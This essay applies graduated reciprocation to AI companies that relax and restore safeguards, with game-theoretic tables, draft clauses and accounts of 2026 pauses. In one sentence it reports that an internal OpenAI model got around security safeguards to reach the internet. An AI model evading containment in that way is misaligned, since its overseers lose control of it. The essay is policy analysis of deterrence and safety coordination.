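The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested Osgood's ideas in the laboratory. In a typical experiment, students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner whose moves the experimenters controlled. Some partners announced that they would cooperate and then did so on schedule, while others followed tit for tat or a more competitive pattern. In a 1978 review in *Psychological Bulletin*, Lindskold found good support for the individual steps of Osgood's method. Announcing an intention to cooperate increased cooperation, repeated concessions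 built trust, and keeping enough power to retaliate protected the side making the concessions. That same year, he and Michael Collins found that the method also worked on groups, which matters here because companies make decisions by committee.

The partners in these studies never wavered or faced an angry board, and the students had little at stake. The experiments support the idea that people respond to concessions that are announced and then kept, but they provide little evidence on whether an organisation could keep making them while losing customers.

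The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found a real case in the summer of 1963, which he described in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967).

| Date in 1963 | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 June | President Kennedy announces that the United States will stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless others test |
| 11 June | The Soviet Union drops its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen; the United States then drops its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN |
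| 15 June | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomes Kennedy's speech and says that his country has stopped producing strategic bombers |
| 20 June | The two governments agree to set up a direct "hot line" |
| 5 August | They sign a treaty with Britain that bans all but underground tests |
| 9 October | Kennedy approves wheat sales to the Soviet Union worth about $250 million |

The exchange slowed in the autumn, and Kennedy's assassination in November ended it. Etzioni pointed out that neither side gave up much in the opening steps, because the United States already had plenty of data from earlier tests and the Soviet bombers were probably due to go out of production anyway.

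Other causes could explain much of the thaw. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, which gave Khrushchev another reason to want better relations with Washington. Negotiations on a test ban had also begun in 1958. Neither side gave up any nuclear weapons, and both kept testing underground.

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used records of events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China over about four decades, scored by how cooperative or hostile each event was. They estimated how far each country's behaviour depended on its own past conduct and on what the other two did. Governments tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, but mostly they continued what they had been doing. A brief gesture therefore achieves little, and a country that wants to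 change a hostile relationship has to keep making concessions for longer than tit for tat would allow.

Such data come largely from news reports, which record speeches and visits better than weapons programmes. Averages over four decades may also hide periods when concessions achieved nothing. The study is still useful for deciding how long an attempt should last, because a rival's initial failure to respond probably reflects habit as much as refusal.

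### Rebuilding safeguards in steps

Developers should immediately restore any safeguard that belongs in the floor, such as weight security or the monitoring of internal agents, whatever rivals do. Restoring it would also make a poor concession, because rivals can't easily see whether it is in place and would not believe a threat to withdraw it.

A filter against misuse on a released model is a better opening concession. An evaluator can measure its strength, and the developer can quickly loosen it again if no rival reciprocates. Measures that turn away many ordinary customers, such as restricting a popular feature to vetted users, should come last.

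The step also has to be larger than the measurement error, or rivals won't notice it. With an error of 0.1, A might raise its safeguards from 0 to 0.2, wait for B to match, then go to 0.5 and finally to 1. If B matches each step a quarter later, both companies have full safeguards in the sixth quarter. At the start, this gradual path is worth 22.3 points to A and 27.0 to B, less than the 26 and 32 they would get if A restored everything at once.

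The slower route is better if A doesn't know whether B will follow. A loses only 0.4 points a quarter by taking the first step, compared with 2 for full safeguards, so it can wait longer for B to respond. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is willing to respond, and that a willing B has a 50% chance of responding in any quarter.

| Quarters without a response | Chance that B is willing | Another quarter at 0.2 is worth the cost | Another quarter at full safeguards is worth the cost |
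|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 18% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 10% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 5% | No | No |

A should therefore hold a small step for three quarters, but full safeguards for only one. If A holds safeguards at 0.2 for three quarters, it loses about 1.1 points in today's terms, and a willing B has an 88% chance to respond in time. If A holds full safeguards for one quarter, it loses 2 points, and B's chance is 50%.

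B has a reason to respond if it believes A will eventually end its concession. If B doesn't respond, it gains an extra 0.8 points a quarter until A gives up, for a total of 12.2, compared with 27.0 if it follows every step. A should therefore announce the end date along with the step, since an open-ended concession would let B keep collecting the extra points.

A company should limit its response to exploitation. If both companies have reached 0.5 and B drops back to 0.2, A should return to 0.2 and wait there rather than abandon the plan. A may also find after a failed attempt that the restored filter costs less than it feared, and can then keep the filter and go no further.

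If leads in AI last, these costs understate A's exposure. A can reduce it by starting with a safeguard that barely slows its own development, or by letting vetted customers keep the access that the filter denies to everyone else. A clause could put the whole procedure like this:

> If we and a rival have both kept safeguards reduced for six months, we will announce and then restore part of a safeguard that an independent evaluator can test. We will keep that step in place for nine months, whatever the rival does. If the rival restores a comparable part of its own, we will take a larger step within three months. If it does not, we may withdraw the step after nine months.

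Inviting a competitor to take the same step still carries some antitrust risk. The risk is probably smaller than if A offered to cancel a relaxation, because A takes the step whether or not B replies.

### What the companies did in 2026

In 2026, AI companies took several unilateral steps, mostly on the speed of development, and urged their rivals to join them. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, were still on hold. Smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI had never paused any development over safety before. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building tools for coordinating this kind of pacing across companies and countries.

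Anthropic did not follow. Four days earlier, it had said that the safeguards described in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI also had its own reasons to pause. It saw danger in its Astra model, and Axios reported that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would otherwise have left. By 11 September, OpenAI had launched Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

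The next day, the leaders of four rival companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were an attempt to capture the regulators or an election-season stunt.

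One part of that day's exchange came close to Osgood's method. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei notes that the White House Accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. The concession was small and public, outsiders could check it, and it did not depend on anyone's reply. It drew a promise from a rival within hours, though making a promise is much easier than slowing down.

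The more demanding steps had little to do with reciprocity. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. In November, Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, citing its own standards for security and alignment. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it still falls short of those standards in January, and that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

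People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the pause, so Anthropic could lose a commercial advantage without slowing the technology much.

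Lifland expects more from Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. He estimates that keeping up this wait throughout a rapid acceleration of AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic's first step is small by this measure too, but Osgood's method allows small first steps as long as larger ones follow.

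OpenAI responded the same day with an essay but announced no new pause. Altman and his co-author, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, called for shared standards so that careful companies would not lose out, but did not explain how to enforce them. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for capability thresholds. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026).

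These events are a weak test of graduated reciprocation. The companies mostly disclosed their pauses after starting them, and they paused because of their own models' behaviour or their own standards. Nobody was trying to reverse a cascade of relaxed safeguards. Still, the episode suggests that rivals copy an easy, visible measure much sooner than a burdensome one, which is a reason to start with a filter or access for an evaluator.

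This method should work better for restoring safeguards than for slowing development. Outsiders can test a filter, but they can't easily verify that a training run hasn't started. A developer that withdraws a filter after nine months may win back its customers, but one that resumes training after a pause can't recover the lost time. Imitation can also speed up development. Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic races in order to lead by example, it induces other companies to race as well as to copy its safety practices.

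### Pauses that end if nobody follows

In autumn 2026, people concerned about AI risk argued over what a company should do if it stops and nobody joins it. The blogger Scott Alexander started the exchange with *Against SURA*. SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that companies worried about AI must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, and that worried employees should quit. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument before criticising it. Alexander's first choice, plan A, is a global pause. He thinks this probably won't happen, so he expects many of the good outcomes to come from a fallback, plan C, in which the most safety-minded companies stay at the frontier. He argues that plan C is less likely to work if those companies stop and their worried employees leave.

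In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, published on 3 November, Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stops research that makes its models more capable and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. It resumes if its pause does not lead others to pause. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than first agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and can adapt the definition as others join.

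This greatly weakens Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its staff and its place in the race and loses only the time it spent waiting. That time could still matter if rivals are a few months behind. Irving's proposal works like the nine-month step above, but with training instead of a filter.

Alexander had also treated getting companies to agree to a conditional pause, in which each stops if the others do, as easier than persuading one to stop alone. Irving disagreed. A company that makes a conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will react, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. A company can start an unconditional pause without making that judgement.

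Irving's point applies to the current clauses, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's depend on evidence about rivals. If a clause let A restore its safeguards after a cascade only once it had confirmed that B was doing the same, both companies' safeguards would probably stay weakened. Under Osgood's method, A can take the first step without knowing B's intentions.

But Irving's pause only postpones the ambiguous judgement, because someone must eventually decide whether rivals have followed. If a rival delays one training run for its own reasons, as OpenAI did in September, the pausing company could count that as a response or ignore it. A clause can make that decision easier by stating in advance what would count as following, such as an evaluator's finding that the rival's filter takes at least ten more hours to defeat.

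The two sides disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander later ranked a mutual pause that includes governments first, and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed, as slowly as possible without losing to China. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) objects to the fallback itself, arguing that a plan to build dangerous AI quickly because "we are the good guys" amounts to openly seeking dominance. A rival could take a company's announcement of such a fallback as proof that its pause was never sincere.

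The Soviet Union tried a pause of this kind in August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests. He extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. That December, the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. In a 1994 article, the defence analyst Richard Bitzinger asked whether arms control in those years had succeeded because of Gorbachev's unilateral steps or in spite of them.

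## Four complete clauses run through the same events

Settling each part of a clause separately can produce a clause that deters nobody. Limits such as forgiving at most 44% of breaches, or copying at least 56% of a rival's relaxation, assume that every other part is at full strength. If B forgives 44% of breaches and copies only 56% of the relaxation in the rest, A's expected loss from a quarter without safeguards falls from 3.6 points to 1.1, which is less than the 2 points A gains by relaxing.

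### One budget for every softening

For a breach that lasts one quarter, the parts combine into a single deterrence condition:

chance of confirmation × chance that the breach is not forgiven × matching rate × 4 × 0.9<sup>(1 + quarters of notice)</sup> ≥ 2

The left side is what A expects to lose, in today's points, and the 2 on the right is what it gains. The table starts with plain tit for tat, and each later row changes one part and keeps the changes above it.

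| Change to B's clause | A's expected loss | Deters A? |
|---|---|---|
| B copies every breach in full a quarter later | 3.60 | Yes |
| An outside check confirms only 81% of breaches | 2.92 | Yes |
| B copies 70% of the relaxation | 2.04 | Barely |
| B gives a quarter's notice | 1.84 | No |
| B raises the matching rate to 80% | 2.10 | Yes |
| B forgives one breach in ten | 1.89 | No |

The factors multiply, and together they can remove at most 44% of the full deterrent. The outside check removes 19%, so the other parts can remove only about 31% of what is left. In a real company, the lawyers might ask for notice, the engineers for an allowance for errors and the board for a gentler response. Each request could be reasonable, and the clause could still fail if it included all of them.

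The condition slightly overstates the deterrent, because A faces a 1% chance of a mistaken response even if it doesn't relax its safeguards. Relaxing them therefore raises the chance of a response by 80 percentage points, which lowers the 2.04 in the table to 2.02.

Watching more rivals also uses up some of the budget. If B has already relaxed because of a mistaken finding about C, a breach by A may add nothing to the response. With six rivals, an outside check, a matching rate of 0.75 and 30 days' notice, A's expected loss is 1.98 points, which is too little. If accused companies can disprove two-thirds of the mistaken findings during the notice period, as assumed earlier, the loss rises to 2.07, so the notice period partly offsets the delay it causes.

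### A clause built from the parts

The following clause combines the choices that survived the earlier tests:

> If an independent evaluator finds that a rival with a model at least as capable as ours has weakened a safeguard against misuse, we will relax our equivalent safeguard by three-quarters of the evaluator's best estimate of that reduction. We will publish the finding and our reasons 30 days beforehand. We will cancel the relaxation only if the evaluator withdraws its finding, or if the rival restores its safeguard and pays the agreed contribution to shared testing. The relaxation ends after 90 days. We will renew it only on a new finding, or once without one if the rival refuses inspection. We will not respond to a lapse of up to 14 days that the rival disclosed promptly and the evaluator judged accidental, or to a relaxation that this clause would permit. Whatever rivals do, we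 will keep our protections for model weights and against biological weapons, our monitoring of AI agents and our testing before release. If we and a rival have both had reduced safeguards for six months, we will restore part of ours first.

The first sentence commits B to respond, whereas OpenAI said only that it "could" adjust. A's expected loss is 2.07 points, so it has a reason to relax if it sees even a 4% chance that B will hold back.

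The clause forgives only short, accidental breaches. Forgiving one breach in ten at random would cut A's loss to 1.86 points. Ignoring a rival's first breach in twelve months would let the rival breach once without penalty.

It also leaves out a protection that seemed sensible on its own, subtracting the margin of error from the evaluator's result. Suppose A halves a safeguard, which gains it 1 point, and the evaluator measures this correctly. If B subtracts 0.1 and responds only to the remaining 0.4, A expects to lose 0.83 points, less than it gained. Without the subtraction, A expects to lose 1.03 points, more than it gained. The drawback of leaving it out is that if the evaluator consistently overstated both companies' relaxations by 0.1, a feud could settle with both of them 0.3 below full safeguards.

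The evaluator compares the two companies' models and doesn't have to decide whether either has crossed a capability threshold. Those decisions have proved hard even for METR, with its inside access to Anthropic.

Evaluators who could do this work are already inside some companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and deciding when to publish. Timing matters because the clause assumes that the evaluator reports within a quarter of the breach. If the finding came about four weeks later than that, A would do better to relax.

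The contribution to shared testing must cost A between about 2.5 and 2.6 points, in today's terms, for each full safeguard it drops for a quarter. A smaller payment would not deter A, because A sometimes escapes detection. Above 2.6 points, A would rather let B relax than pay.

The floor limits what the clause can punish. If A weakened its protections against biological weapons, B would publish the finding but couldn't respond in kind, so A would lose only reputation and perhaps customers. A drafter might want to add cyber safeguards to the floor. OpenAI reports that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. Such an attack could do damage that no later filter would undo. But adding a safeguard to the floor also lets rivals drop it without B responding in kind.

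### The three events

Suppose B watches six rivals, including A, that all have models with dangerous cyber capabilities. In the first event, A cuts its filter against cyber misuse to half strength for one quarter and then restores it, which gains it 1 point. In the second, B wrongly concludes that A has done this. In the third, A restores its filter after B has already responded to a real breach.

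The first clause in the table lets B drop all its safeguards on its own judgement, with no end date. B's team catches 90% of breaches and wrongly accuses each careful rival in 20% of quarters. The assembled clause uses the outside check and the notice period. For now, B's response harms A as much as it would if they were the only two developers.

"C" marks an entry calculated from the running example. "W" marks a judgement based on the clause's wording.

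| Clause | A halves its filter for a quarter | B raises a false alarm | A restores its filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full relaxation on B's own judgement, no end date | C: A ends up 0.46 points ahead | C: B wrongly accuses at least one rival in 74% of quarters; each company's prospects then fall to 10 points | W: B need not restore anything. C: A loses 2 points a quarter by restoring alone |
| OpenAI's section 4.3 | W: OpenAI has no ground to respond once A has restored. C: A ends up 1 point ahead | W: No outsider has to confirm the breach. C: A loses up to 2 points a quarter, with no end date | W: OpenAI must be more protective than A again, but need not check A's level |
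| Anthropic's Appendix A and marginal-risk route | W: No safeguard falls automatically. C: A ends up between 0.06 and 1 point ahead | W: The promise to match careful rivals may lapse; Anthropic's own plan continues | W: The promise returns only with strong evidence about every relevant rival |
| Assembled clause | C: A ends up 0.03 points behind | C: B wrongly relaxes in 2% of quarters; A loses 1.5 points over 90 days | W: B's relaxation ends by day 90 |

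Only the assembled clause deters A, and it does so by a tiny amount.

The harshest clause fails because B will probably drop its safeguards soon even if A behaves well, over a mistake about somebody else. A can therefore expect only 12.6 points even if nobody breaches. A breach gains A 1 point and raises the chance of collapse in the next quarter from 74% to 97%, an expected loss of about 0.54 points. However much A valued the future, that loss would never exceed 0.62 points.

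If B's team wrongly accused each rival in only 5% of quarters, A would lose 3.5 points by breaching and would be deterred. Even then, false alarms would reduce the value of good behaviour from 30 points to 15.9. This clause needs better evidence more than any of the others but has no provision for getting it.

Section 4.3 works better against a lasting breach. If A kept its filter at half strength permanently, OpenAI could lower its own to just above that level, and A would lose almost 2 points a quarter from then on. A would gain 1 point a quarter from the breach, so it would be deterred if it thought the chance of such a response was above about 56%. That chance is hard to estimate because an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In a short breach, A can restore its filter before OpenAI has confirmed anything.

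Calling this a drafting error would be unfair, because section 4.3 rests on the rival's lack of safeguards, which ends when the rival restores them. The assembled clause can lower B's filter after A's is working again, when B's filter is most useful to the public. A company would have to accept this for the threat to work against short breaches. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework is a chance to decide which purpose the clause should serve.

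The range for Anthropic's policy depends on how a rival reads it. In the earlier example with six careful competitors, Anthropic's promise to match them applied only 26% of the time, because Anthropic otherwise lacked enough evidence. If A's breach always ended the promise, and Anthropic then dropped every safeguard for a quarter, A would expect to lose 0.26 × 3.6 = 0.94 points. That is less than the 1 point A gains, and the actual loss would be smaller because Anthropic would keep the measures in its own plan. If Anthropic's conduct did not change, A would keep the whole point.

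A rival would also struggle to know when Appendix A applies, because the promise to match competitors covers highly capable models and outsiders can't easily tell when Anthropic will decide that it has one. According to Zinner, Anthropic said in an earlier amendment to its prospectus only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for automated research, which it now says it has met.

Appendix A works much better than section 4.3 in the second event. A false alarm about one rival can release Anthropic from a promise, but if Anthropic then relied on that rival's conduct to go ahead, it would still have to make and publish a marginal-risk case. Appendix A is also the only one of the four clauses under which a rival's improvement can make the developer do better than before. If A came back with a significantly stronger filter that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic would have to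 make a significant effort to match it.

### When the response falls on everybody

The table assumes that the loss from B's relaxation falls entirely on A. In a market of seven, that loss is spread across six companies, so after a full breach A would lose about 0.35 points from B's response instead of 2.07. Four of the six rivals had to respond to deter A under plain tit for tat with certain detection, but all six must respond under the assembled clause, because A would lose only 1.72 points if five did.

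One company can't fix this by drafting its own clause more carefully. Even with a matching rate of 1, at least five of the six companies would have to adopt the clause. It therefore has little effect unless companies adopt it as a shared standard. If only B adopts it, A also has no reason to pay the contribution, because avoiding the relaxation is worth much less to A than the payment.

If all seven companies have the clause and share the evaluator's verdict, A's breach does not start a cascade. When A halves its filter, each of the other six lowers its own by 0.375 for 90 days, and these responses trigger no others because the clause permits them. But each of the six earns 2.5 points that quarter, half a point less than if none of them had responded, so they would all like to cancel the responses. A's payment to shared testing is meant to make the responses unnecessary, but A will pay only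 if it believes the six would carry them out.

### How much error the assembled clause can stand

The clause deters A from a full breach by a margin of 0.07 points, so small changes in the assumptions can make it fail. The table varies how much a developer values the next quarter relative to this one. The second column gives the largest gain from a full breach at which the clause still deters the breach. The gain in the running example is 2 points.

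| Weight on next quarter | Largest gain deterred by the assembled clause | Largest gain deterred by plain tit for tat | Matching rate needed if the gain is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.22 | 3.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 2.07 | 3.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 1.92 | 3.4 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 1.77 | 3.2 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 1.48 | 2.8 | None is enough |

With the weight at 0.9, the clause fails once the gain exceeds 2.07 points. With the gain at 2, it fails once the weight falls below 0.88. In yearly terms, the clause holds for a developer that values a point next year at 66% of a point now, and fails for one that values it at less than 59%. Nobody could measure a rival's patience precisely enough to tell these two developers apart.

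The gain is also hard to estimate because it depends on which safeguard the rival drops. OpenAI reports that its stricter research security "incurred great cost and delays", and the cost of its monitoring varies widely between workloads. Monitoring is part of the floor, but if other safeguards vary as much, a clause that deters A from dropping one safeguard could fail to deter it from dropping another. A company would also be most tempted to drop the expensive safeguards.

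Some evidence suggests that the gain from relaxing is smaller than the example assumes. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports a recent case. A company that chooses such delays has less to gain from relaxing than one that cares only about speed. But the clause has to deter the least scrupulous developer, and Anthropic's conduct reveals little about that developer.

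A lasting lead is the worse problem. If 4% of A's advantage carried over into the next quarter, A's gain would exceed what the clause takes away. An advantage that lasted two full quarters would defeat even plain tit for tat.

The easiest repair is a longer response. If B relaxed for 120 days instead of 90, A would lose about 2.7 points by breaching. The clause would then hold until the weight on next quarter fell below about 0.74, or 31% over a year, and it could deter A even if 38% of A's advantage carried over into the next quarter. But A would lose 2 points from a false alarm instead of 1.5, and the public would have B's weaker filter for a third longer, probably after A had restored its own.

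A drafter could get a similar result by raising the matching rate to 0.97, but mistakes would then take much longer to die out. If each company misjudges the other by 0.1, a rate that high could take both down to the floor. The longer, 120-day limit is probably the better choice because it keeps the matching rate at three-quarters, where errors shrink with each round. Even with that limit, the clause won't work if leads last for several quarters or if only some of the rivals adopt it.
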